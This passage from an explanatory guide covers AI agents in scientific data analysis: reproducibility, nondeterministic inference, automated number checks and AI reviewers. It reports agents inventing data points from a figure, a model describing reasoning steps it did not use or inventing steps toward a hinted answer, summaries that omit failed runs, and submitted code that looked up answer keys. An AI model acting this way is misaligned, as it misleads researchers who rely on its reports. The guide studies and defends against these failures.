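In the second case, Codex with ChatGPT 5.4 had to read experimental measurements from a published figure. It captured some of the trends but left out some data points and made up others, without indicating any uncertainty. The researchers had to digitise the figure by hand. If they had used the invented points, the comparison with the experiment would have been meaningless even if every later calculation was correct.

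Errors can also enter after the calculation, when an agent interprets its results. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a system that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours, then writes reports that cite code or literature for every statement. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited code or papers. They tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it:

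| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

With only 19 interpretations, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is wide, from about 36% to 77%. Still, the drop is expected, since an interpretation can fail if the analysis or the literature is wrong, or if the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

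The scientists rejected a data statement if their own analysis gave a different result. Two competent analysts can get different results from the same data, so the eight statements that failed did not necessarily come from coding errors.

### When several methods are defensible

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents analyse the same ten years of trading in one investment fund. The middle half of the agents' estimates of the change in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between measuring volume in dollars and measuring it in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of estimates spanned at most 0.25 points. Neither measure is a mistake, and a reviewer who looked only for bugs would find nothing wrong.

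Such choices can reverse a conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a fixed question, a dataset and a definition of the quantity to estimate, and collected 4,946 runs across three datasets. Independent runs often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, even after an AI auditor had removed the flawed analyses. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was also 34 to 66 percentage points higher when agents were prompted to seek confirmation than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible.

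A multiverse analysis deals with this by running many defensible combinations of choices and reporting how the result varies. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, built this method into Brain Researcher, a harness for agents that analyse brain scans. In one project, the agent ran 480 versions of an analysis comparing 182 people with schizophrenia and 181 without. One hypothesis was that the groups differed more in connections between brain networks than in connections within them.

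For this hypothesis, the 480 versions reduced to 24 distinct comparisons, and 12 supported it. The result depended entirely on how the agent measured a connection. All of the comparisons that used Pearson or Spearman correlation supported the hypothesis. None did with partial correlation, which removes the influence of other brain regions, or with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. An agent that ran only one version would have reported a clear yes or a clear no. Brain Researcher recorded the claim as "qualified".

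In a second project, on cocaine use disorder, the agent tested five expected links between brain connectivity and behaviour across 36 versions of the analysis, and none of the links held up.

A multiverse analysis can itself contain a silent error. In the schizophrenia project, a server fault passed part of the work to a general-purpose coding agent, whose scoring rule was in effect the first of these two lines:

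```python
supports = p_value < 0.05
supports = (p_value < 0.05) & (difference > 0)
```

The first line counts a strong result in the wrong direction as support for the hypothesis, so the hypothesis appeared to hold in nearly every version. The automated review missed the error. A human reviewer found it by looking at the code and the results, and the team then added a check on direction.

In the drug trial, 23 points is an error only because the protocol specifies how to count the dropouts. Without the protocol, an analyst could argue for leaving them out. For anything the protocol doesn't specify, the analyst still needs to either decide in advance or compare the alternatives.

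### SQL or Python

The choice of programming language can affect accuracy too, but two 2026 studies disagree about which is better. Hasegawa and colleagues found that Python did far better than SQL on government data. Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *BIRD-Persona*, found that SQL was more accurate than pandas, Python's main library for tables, for eight of nine models. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash:

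| Study | Data | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasegawa and colleagues | 145 questions about government files | 24.1% | 54.5% |
| Hill and colleagues | About 1,500 database tasks in several phrasings | 74.1% | 67.4% |

The ranking reversed for the same model, probably because of the tasks. *BIRD-Persona* uses databases with orderly tables and declared column types, which suit SQL. The government files contain numbers stored as text, inconsistent dates and subtotals, which a Python program can inspect and clean step by step. The SQL queries on these files also had more syntax errors and wrong columns than the Python programs.

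Each benchmark may also favour questions that are natural to express in the language its reference answers were first written in. The database questions originally had SQL answers, which Hu and colleagues later translated into Python. Language models wrote the Python answers to the questions about government files, and people corrected them.

Python requires the model to spell out steps that a database handles automatically. In Hu and colleagues' tests, logic errors made up 17.5% of the failures in Python and 0.3% of those in SQL. Missing values are one source of error. If two tables both contain rows with a missing patient number, pandas matches those rows to each other in a join, while SQL normally does not. A translation from one language to the other can therefore look faithful but change the result.

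Stronger models handled Python better. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 52.9% with SQL and 36.0% with Python, while the larger Qwen3-Max scored about 63% with both. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two languages perform equally well once the question is clear. This was true of the mid-sized Qwen3-32B but not of Qwen3-Max, which scored 80.1% with SQL and 73.2% with Python after the questions were clarified. Hill and colleagues also found that precise questions, naming the tables and columns, helped SQL more than Python.

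The better first choice is SQL for data already in a well-organised database and Python for loose or untidy files. The investigator should name the language in her instructions. In Wu and colleagues' study, the agent switched from R to Python on its own in the run with the inflated concordance.

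## What to keep so that others can rerun the analysis

A reviewer can find a wrong join or a mistakenly strict inequality only if the program still exists. She also needs the data the program read and software that behaves as it did during the original analysis. Scientists were losing scripts and overwriting spreadsheets long before AI agents arrived, so standards for what to keep already exist.

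### What science already asks for

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility from replicability, which people often confuse. A result is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions of analysis give consistent results. It is replicable if a new study of the same question, with its own data, gives a consistent result. A second researcher with the same data and code can often expect exactly the same numbers, but even a well-run trial may fail to replicate.

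The National Academies recommend sharing the input data, the methods (ideally as code that runs) and a description of the computing environment, including the operating system, hardware and software libraries. If a step cannot be repeated exactly, researchers should also share its intermediate results. Having a model label 400 clinic notes is one such step, so researchers should save and share the labels.

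Journals and funders can turn such advice into rules with the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines. Grant, Corker and colleagues (2026), in *TOP 2025*, describe the current version, which offers three levels for data and for code:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosed | The researchers state whether the data or code is available, and where |
| Shared and cited | The researchers cite data or code in a trusted repository |
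| Certified | An independent party confirms that the deposit follows good practice |

None of these levels requires anyone to run the code. A separate standard, computational reproducibility, requires an independent party to obtain the reported results from the same data and procedures. Another, results transparency, requires an independent party to check that the researchers did not select results based on how they came out.

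The Center for Open Science's *Announcing a new resource for journals and publishers* reports that papers in journals with strong sharing policies were easier to reproduce. The policies probably help, although careful researchers may also be more likely to publish in those journals.

### Why publishing the code is not enough

A Jupyter notebook is a document that holds code, its output and explanatory text together, and many agents produce them. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected the notebooks that accompanied 3,467 papers and tried to rerun them automatically:

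| Stage | Notebooks remaining |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Came with a standard list of required software packages | 15,817 |
| All listed packages installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Of the 10,388 notebooks that they could attempt, 11.6% ran and 8.5% gave identical results. Another 324 ran but gave different results.

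About 9,100 notebooks stopped with an error. In 72% of these, every listed package had installed, but the list was incomplete and Python could not find or load a package the code needed. In another 14%, a file was missing, either because the authors had not uploaded it or because the code looked for it in a folder on their own computer. These figures show how little published code works as it stands, but not that the science was wrong, since a person could have repaired many of the notebooks. One trial run on a clean machine would have exposed most of the problems.

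Notebooks also let an analyst run blocks of code in any order. If she calculates the response rates and then goes back and fills in missing values, the rates on the page no longer match the data in memory. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* mentions this problem in connection with an earlier study of notebooks on GitHub, of which about 24% ran and 4% gave the original results. An agent working in one long Python session can make the same mistake, because its final script may rely on a variable from a step it has since deleted. The harness should therefore run the finished script in a new session before accepting the result.

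Missing data is harder to replace than a missing package. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) classifies, by the reason for failure, 420 claims from 20 papers that AI agents tried and failed to reproduce. The data was unavailable for 212 of them. Another 39 had other data-related explanations, such as records or population totals that had changed since publication. The original paper did not fully specify the analysis in 47 cases, and the agent was at fault in 48.

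Links also stop working. When Samuel and Mietchen ran their study in 2021, 49 GitHub repositories were inaccessible, and all 49 were still inaccessible when they ran it again in 2023. This is a good reason to store files in an archive that promises to keep them.

### Running the code again and asking the agent again

Rerunning the original code repeats every choice made in the first run, but an agent given the same request again may choose differently, even at the planning stage. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent running Claude Fable 5 wrote a research plan 30 times from the same document. The plans overlapped substantially, with similarity scores between 0.61 and 0.86, but differed in their proposed models and data analysis.

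Small choices can add up to a large disagreement between runs. *Nutrition Data Infrastructure for the AI Era* (2026) had agents estimate how strongly the diets of 50 people would raise their blood sugar, which required matching each food with a value in published tables. Two runs of the same model, with the same tables, disagreed on 86 of 422 foods. "White rice" matched 61 records, and one run picked a value of 62 while the other picked 72. One run wrote 91 keyword searches, and the other searched by broad categories.

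The researchers then gave the agents a fixed, versioned lookup table that already contained the matches. All 12 runs, by several models, produced identical values. The table could still contain poor matches, but a nutritionist can now inspect them once, and it is clear which matches each run used.

Asking the agent again remains useful for testing how much an answer depends on the agent's choices. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* recommends many runs, with models from at least two providers, though its evidence comes from a single task and dataset. A reader who wants to know where the 15 percentage points came from still needs the original program.

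### Why a model's answer can change with random sampling turned off

One way to try to make the agent itself repeatable is to set its temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0. A model generates text by giving every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

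Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on an open Qwen3 model at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

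The cause begins with rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits:

```python
print((0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3)  # 0.6000000000000001
print(0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3))  # 0.6
```

A common explanation is that a graphics chip, or GPU, does many additions at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this misses the main cause: the same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result each time. The trouble comes from other people's requests:

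1. A server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. The busier the server, the larger the batch.
2. To run efficiently, the software divides its long sums differently for different batch sizes.
3. The additions therefore happen in a different order, and the probabilities change very slightly.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can put the other one first. The model then builds the rest of its text on a different word.

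In an agent's program, the tied tokens might be `>` and `>=`, the difference that changed the cohort in the eye-clinic study.

The lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the researchers had not fully optimised the software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running open models, built on this work within weeks. A scientist who runs an open model on her own machine can use a deterministic mode like this, but a customer of a commercial service can do so only if the provider offers one.

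Even then, the answer may change on a different chip or with a new software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses depend on the batch size and on the number and type of GPUs. The effect is largest in models that reason at length before answering, because a rounding difference near the start can change the reasoning that follows.

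### What seeds and version numbers fix

A seed is a starting number for a random-number generator. With the same seed and the same software, a program draws the same "random" sample every time. Pinning a version means recording exactly which release of each package the program used and installing that one for every rerun. Both are worth doing, but neither covers everything that can change:

| Why a repeat may differ | What prevents it |
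|---|---|
| The program draws random numbers | A seed set in the program |
| A new release of a package behaves differently | Pinned versions |
| Someone has edited the data file | An untouched copy and a fingerprint |
| The model picks its words at random | Temperature 0, or a seed if the provider offers one |
| The load on the server alters the model's arithmetic | Software that adds in a fixed order |
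| The provider withdraws or replaces the model | Saved code and saved model outputs |

The first three rows concern re-execution, and the investigator can deal with all of them herself. The last three concern the model, and she often can't control them. If she saves the program and any judgements the model made, she can reproduce the reported number without running the model.

Rounding also makes some programs give slightly different results on different hardware. For these programs, the investigator should state in advance how closely a rerun must match the original result, for example to three decimal places.

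### A model's explanation is not a record of its calculation

When the model computes an answer itself, there is no program to save. The model can explain how it got the answer, but that explanation may not be a reliable record of the computation.

An agent's explanation of how it computed an answer may not match what it did, so the explanation can't replace a record of the computation. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that it had to end in 5 because 6 + 9 does, and the two together gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

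The answer was right and the explanation gave a valid method, but not the one the researchers had observed. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance.

A reader who has only Claude's written steps can't tell whether they match what it did internally. They did match when Claude found the square root of 0.64. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer.

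This evidence comes from simple problems and a small, older model, and the tracing method captures only part of what the model computes. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words also takes hours of human work, so nobody could use the method to audit a count of 120 patients.

If the model writes out a tally for each patient, the investigator can compare the tally with the spreadsheet and find the row where it goes wrong. This checks the answer, but the written steps may not show how the model reached it. With a program, she can read the same lines that the interpreter runs.

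That applies only to the lines that run. Comments in code are explanations too, and the interpreter ignores them:

```python
# Count dropouts as non-responders
trial["responded"] = trial["response"].map({"yes": 1, "no": 0})
```

The comment describes what the protocol requires, but the line below it excludes the dropouts. A reviewer who reads only the comments would approve a program that prints 0.23.

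### Seven things to keep for one number

For the 15 percentage points, a complete record would contain the following:

| What to keep | In the drug trial | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data and its fingerprint | The original `trial.csv` | Someone corrects a row, and the number no longer matches |
| Code | The final script, after a run in a new session | Nobody can see how it treated the blanks |
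| Environment | Operating system, and Python and package versions | The script crashes or behaves differently |
| Seed | None for this number, but one for choosing which notes the clinician labels | A rerun picks different notes |
| Output file | `result.json`, which the script writes | The only copy of the result is the one the model typed |
| Link from the text to the output | A pointer from the sentence to the entry in `result.json` | The drug arm's rate appears as the placebo rate |
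| Failed and discarded runs | The version that printed 0.23, and why the investigator rejected it | Readers see only the analysis that someone liked best |

She should keep the protocol with them.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file. If anyone changes a single cell, the string changes completely. The original script needs only a few more lines to save the fingerprint, the versions and the result together:

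```python
import hashlib, json, platform
from pathlib import Path
import pandas as pd

trial = pd.read_csv("trial.csv")
trial["responded"] = trial["response"] == "yes"
rates = trial.groupby("arm")["responded"].mean()

record = {
    "response_rate_difference": round(rates["drug"] - rates["placebo"], 3),
    "patients": len(trial),
    "data_sha256": hashlib.sha256(Path("trial.csv").read_bytes()).hexdigest(),
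    "system": platform.platform(),
    "python": platform.python_version(),
    "pandas": pd.__version__,
}
Path("result.json").write_text(json.dumps(record, indent=2))
```

With these files, software can also recompute the number automatically before the report goes out.

People are most likely to throw away the runs they don't report, and agents have made those runs more important to keep because an agent can try twenty analyses in an afternoon. If a drug had no effect and the twenty tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach the usual 5% significance threshold would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Bertran and colleagues write of their thousands of AI analyses that when defensible analyses are easy to produce, it is easy to report only the convenient ones.

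Reading the final report more carefully is unlikely to reveal the selection. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents personas with different beliefs. The agents analysed the same data and often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their assigned beliefs. Even so, 86% of their reports passed an AI review of the methods, and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts.

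For each discarded run, it is enough to keep the script, its output and a sentence on why the run was dropped. The harness should save the script and output automatically, because an agent's own summary may leave things out, as Claude's did after the crash in the eye-clinic study.

### How data-to-paper links each number to its code

Of these items, ordinary tools handle the link from text to output worst. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) describes data-to-paper, a system that creates these links as it writes. It takes a dataset and guides several language-model agents through 17 steps, from exploring the data to writing the paper. The model writes the analysis code, and the system runs it and saves the output. At each step the model receives only selected results from earlier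 steps, which makes it possible to trace the numbers it cites.

A reader of the finished paper can click on a number and follow it back. For the drug trial, the chain would look like this:

1. The text reports a difference of 15 percentage points.
2. The number links to a note with the formula, 100 × (0.45 − 0.30), and an explanation.
3. The note links to the table that contains 0.45 and 0.30.
4. The table links to the output file from which the system made it.
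5. The output file links to the lines of code that produced it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' claim-to-evidence checker has to reconstruct such links afterwards by comparing words and numbers, whereas here the links exist from the start and software verifies them. If a sentence gave 45% as the placebo rate, a reader who followed the link would find the drug arm's row and see the mistake.

The links do not make the analysis or the conclusions correct. Ifargan and colleagues let the system choose its own questions for ten papers, and two contained fundamental errors. One of the two had a correct analysis but drew conclusions that went beyond it. They also had the system repeat two published studies. On the simpler one, all ten papers had a correct analysis, but two misinterpreted the results. On the other, which compared several predictive models, 90% of the papers contained errors on the full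 task, and 10% to 20% did when the system had to build fewer models. With two or three one-sentence comments from a person, usually given while it was writing code, the system produced accurate papers even on the full task.

The experiments used early ChatGPT models, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. The chain of links doesn't depend on the model, though. A laboratory could build a simpler version in which the report template reads each number from `result.json`.

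### When researchers cannot share the data

Researchers cannot always share their data, and patient records are the obvious example. The National Academies exempt data that researchers cannot legally share. Grant and colleagues allow exceptions for ethical, legal and proprietary reasons, and where communities have rights over their data. Researchers can still state that the data exists, where it is and who may apply to see it.

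Readers can check much of the analysis without the records. If the investigator publishes the script, they can compare it with the protocol line by line. She can also supply an invented data file that has the same columns and some blanks, after working out the right answer for it by hand. Readers can then run the script on this file to see how the script treats dropouts. The file needs a clear label and a separate folder so that no agent mistakes it for the trial data.

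The trial's whole response table has only six summary counts, which are enough for anyone to calculate the difference with or without the dropouts. Very small counts, such as the two blanks in the placebo arm, can sometimes help identify a patient, so the hospital may want to approve the table before it is shared.

Checking the counts themselves requires access to the records. An independent statistician can run the script inside the hospital's secure system and report whether it gives 0.15, the kind of verification the TOP guidelines describe. The fingerprint then shows that she used the same file as the investigator. It should cover the whole file, because a fingerprint of a single patient number gives little protection. An outsider could calculate the fingerprints of all possible numbers and look for a match.

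The record of the agent's work can also leak the data. The harness's log contains every row the model retrieved, error messages may quote cell contents, and the saved labels from the rash count include phrases copied from patients' notes. The investigator has to remove this data before she publishes the record, and keep the complete version where an auditor with permission can read it.

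## Checking the numbers before anyone relies on them

The saved files let anyone check the 15 percentage points later, but the safety board needs a number it can trust when it meets. Software can run some checks while the agent is still writing the report. Others need a reviewer, either a person or another model.

### A short program behind every number

An agent that revises a report several times can change a number by accident. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, give the example of an accuracy that is 81.8% in the data and becomes 84.8% in the third revision, while a table two pages later still shows the true value. Their software, also called PaperAnchor, looks for such errors after every edit:

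1. Before the agent starts writing, the software records a fingerprint of every file in the project, so it can tell later whether anyone has touched the data.
2. For each number that the agent adds or changes, it puts an invisible tag in the text and writes a "recipe". This is a short Python function that calculates the unrounded value from the raw data, with a one-line description of what it calculates.
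3. After the edit, the harness automatically runs a program called a hook. The hook reruns the recipes and compares their results with the printed numbers.
4. If a number fails, the agent receives a message with the line and the value from the recipe. Its instructions are to make sure the recipe calculates what the sentence claims and then correct the number, but never to adjust the recipe to fit the text.

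A recipe for the placebo arm's response rate would look roughly like this:

```python
@source("placebo_rate", means="% of all placebo patients who responded")
def placebo_rate():
    trial = pd.read_csv("trial.csv")
    placebo = trial[trial["arm"] == "placebo"]
    return 100 * (placebo["response"] == "yes").mean()
```

It returns 30.0. If the agent writes that 45% of placebo patients responded, the number fails the check, even though 45% is a real result from the same trial. The claim-to-evidence checker could miss this swap because it does not recalculate anything.

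A number has to satisfy three rules:

1. The recipe's value must round to the printed number.
2. The recipe must read at least one raw data file, and every file it reads must be unchanged since the start. Written notes don't count as data. An agent therefore can't save an invented value in a new file and cite that.
3. The recipe may not contain the printed number or round its own result.

The rounding rule, as a formula, is

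|*r* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ,

where *r* is the recipe's value, *v* is the printed number and *d* is its number of decimal places. For 84.8, *d* is 1, so the two values may differ by at most 0.05. The recipe gives 81.8421, which differs by 2.9579, and the number fails. The correct figure, 81.8, differs by only 0.0421 and passes. The rule also catches small slips, such as a 15.1 that one agent printed where the data gave 15.04.

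The check uses no language model. Nguyen and Bagci timed it on eight papers with 21 to 194 tagged numbers each. It took about a second or less on six of them, and about 10 and 80 seconds on the other two, whose recipes reread large files.

### Offering a check and running it automatically

Nguyen and Bagci also tested whether it matters when the check runs. They took drafts from eight research projects and made three versions of each, with different planted errors, for a total of 24 papers and 138 errors. Most papers had six. Four of these improved a result of the paper's own method by 6% to 13%, and the other two changed a last digit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper in response to a review, under seven conditions:

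| Condition | Errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| The agent may run the check | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| The harness refuses some edits at random | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Another model audits the finished paper | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| The check runs after each edit and reports failures | 0.00 | 8.7 |
| The check blocks edits that fail | 0.00 | 19.9 |
| Software fills in each number from its recipe | 0.00 | 7.8 |

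No errors remained when the check ran automatically, but when the agent could choose whether to run it, about as many remained as with no check. Blocking edits took more than twice as many turns as reporting failures and removed no more errors. Nearly half of the errors remained after random refusals, so making the agent try again is not enough.

The audit at the end, by Claude Opus 5.5, did nearly as well. But it also led the agent to change 14 numbers that were correct according to their recipes, 13 of them because of one disputed count in a paper.

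An agent might defend errors that make its results look good. To test this, Nguyen and Bagci added a note from the "lead author" telling the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. With automatic feedback, the agent still corrected all 96 of the errors that favoured the paper's method.

When the check was optional, Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper and Claude Opus 5.5 left none, but neither model was tested without the check for comparison. A laboratory that doesn't know how its model will behave should run the check automatically. Requiring a recipe for every number also makes agents report less. They added 10 to 13 new numbers per paper under that requirement, compared with about 31 when they had no rules.

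### When the recipe calculates the wrong thing

Every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe, so the study tested PaperAnchor under favourable conditions. Nguyen and Bagci therefore also looked at errors that agents had made themselves. They randomly sampled 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers, and about 4% were wrong. People recomputed 122 of the 300 by hand, including all the suspicious ones, and found 16 errors. PaperAnchor caught 14 of these and raised 27 false alarms. A check that looked for matching values in the project's files caught 3.

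In both errors that PaperAnchor missed, the recipe calculated something close to what the sentence described. One paper reported 14 data series, and its recipe counted 14 entries, but two were variants of other series, so the right number was 12.

The drug trial could go wrong in the same way. A recipe that skips the blank cells gives a difference of 22.97 points. The report gives 23, so the number satisfies all three rules. The agent's description, "difference in response rates", would also match the sentence. Someone has to compare the recipe with the protocol to find the mistake.

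An audit by Claude Opus 5.5, working from the raw data, caught 12 of the 16 errors and raised 10 false alarms. It and PaperAnchor missed different errors, so together they caught all 16. Nguyen and Bagci suggest recomputing the numbers at every edit and occasionally running an audit to check what the numbers mean.

### Reviewers that read only the text

Many systems that write papers use a language model as a reviewer and keep revising until its score stops rising. Nguyen and Bagci tested such reviewers on 60 recent papers. When they changed five numbers in a paper so that they contradicted the rest of it, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the average score fell by just 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, depending on the model. That is less than the average difference of 4.8 points between two Claude Haiku 5.5 reviews of the same unchanged paper. An agent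 that looks only at the score therefore gets almost no signal that its numbers are wrong. It would do better to check each number questioned in the review.

The number of errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the system and its prompt. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 177 errors into astrophysics papers and 180 into machine-learning papers. Claude Code found 28.8% of the errors in the astrophysics papers with a free-form prompt. With a structured prompt, it was one of three systems that found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. Two open-weight models designed to review papers found almost none.

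Reviewers can also object to sound work. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, followed 936 agents that 35 laboratories ran for twelve weeks. The agents wrote studies with code and data and reviewed each other's work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that one of the laboratories founded a journal whose referees were models that read only the text. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the journal's editor, also an agent, wrote that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

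These counts give a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 38%, which add up to 106% when summed before rounding. For a referee that objected at random, the sum would be 100%. An objection from one of these referees was therefore little evidence that a draft was flawed, though 16 pairs is a small sample.

The criticisms became more useful once a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Without these tests, authors would have kept many wrong conclusions by dismissing every criticism, or given up many results that held by accepting every major one. The scripts may also contain mistakes, but authors can inspect and rerun them.

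Reading the code also worked well. When the referees ran out of credit, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found that the code did not support the claims in any of them. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

### Comparing the result with the plan

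Reviewers have particular trouble noticing that something is missing. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) prepared eight pairs of study packages, with one sound package and one containing a single fault in each pair, and showed them one at a time to 18 model judges. When the fault left a contradiction in the package, such as a broad claim beside narrow evidence, 16 to 18 of the judges flagged it. Only two noticed that a package didn't explain how the researchers had divided their data, and only one noticed that a required results file was missing. Judges who didn't flag a faulty package never called it sound, but said they couldn't tell or failed to return a verdict.

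Suppose two trials produce identical reports, neither with a table of side effects, but only one trial's protocol requires the table. Even a perfect reader who sees only the reports can't tell which one is incomplete.

Waks and Glocker propose a study contract that a person approves before the agent starts. It sets out the question, the data, the comparisons, the measures, the planned runs, the evidence each claim needs, and the changes the agent may make without asking. Software then compares the contract with what happened. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24, and retrying a failed run does not add to the total. A list like this would have exposed the four experiments that Claude Fable 5's launch script left out in *Into the Unknown*.

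The checking software found all eight faults and raised no false alarms. But it had the approved plan and a rule written for each fault, and the judges had neither, so the comparison doesn't show that software is a better reviewer. It still suggests giving any reviewer the plan (in the drug trial, the protocol) along with the results.

### How people check an agent's analysis

Researchers often check AI-written code by running it and looking at the output. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a recent task. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher described running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The true rates could be higher, because people may have done checks they didn't write down. Researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably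 related to the checks they reported. It depended more on their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

The trial's program can skip the dropouts and still run without crashing, so someone has to look at how it treats the data to find the error. People may do so only when they are suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 22 professional analysts checked AI-written analyses. The analysts first looked at what the tool had done and, when something looked wrong, checked whether the results made sense.

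People are less likely to suspect an error when they welcome the result. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on 1,036 candidates for research jobs at the World Bank. The candidates wrote their own code to estimate how a teaching programme had affected test scores. The true effect was about zero, and the documentation explained that missing scores were recorded as 99. The candidates had just read about six similar programmes, all of which had worked. Leaving in the 99s made the new programme look harmful in some candidates' data and effective in others'. Candidates were almost 20% more likely to catch the error when it led to the unexpected result. An investigator who hopes that her drug works may therefore look less closely at a difference of 23 points than at one of 5.

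People who see only an explanation of the analysis have a harder job. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals written descriptions of AI analyses, with the code hidden. They warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most. The participants still often missed flaws that could have led to bad decisions. They noticed faulty steps more often than missing ones, much like the model judges in Waks and Glocker's test.

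The layout of the explanation could affect whether participants noticed a mistake. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, Virk and Liu broke the explanation into clear steps, and eight of nine noticed. When they also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did. The groups were small, and the alternatives helped on some other tasks, but a longer explanation isn't always easier to check.

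Experts can use their knowledge of the subject to check results. For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Anthropic's Claude Science to analyse their own tissue images. The biologists consulted images 101 times and code 31 times. They glanced at a result 104 times and inspected one closely 75 times. Hugie and colleagues noted only two times when someone recomputed a number.

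Looking at the images was sensible, since they were the raw data, but it did not always lead to the right conclusion. One biologist attributed some unusually large cells to the type of tissue, when the actual cause was that the agent had used a method of drawing cell boundaries that did not suit the tissue.

Checking takes time, partly because the reviewer first has to get the data into a form she can inspect. In a session of about an hour, the same biologist tried to open the cell boundaries in a familiar image viewer, failed, and needed another 24 minutes to get them open. Hugie and colleagues also cite a study in which 21 programmers averaged 22.4% of their time, or about 13 minutes per hour, thinking about and checking a coding assistant's suggestions.

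### Is code worth having if nobody reads it?

If reviewers mostly run the code and glance at the result, a script may do little more than make the number look trustworthy. Some evidence suggests that misplaced trust reduces checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed briefs drafted by another model, 30% of which contained an error. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment tested only one model, but a person who assumes that code makes errors rare could easily check less too.

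Automatic checks can create false confidence too. In early runs of PaperAnchor, a hook that exceeded its time limit did nothing, and another version missed edits the agent made through the command line. Both failures looked like a pass. Nguyen and Bagci recommend logging every decision the hook makes. A laboratory can also occasionally plant a wrong number to see whether the check catches it.

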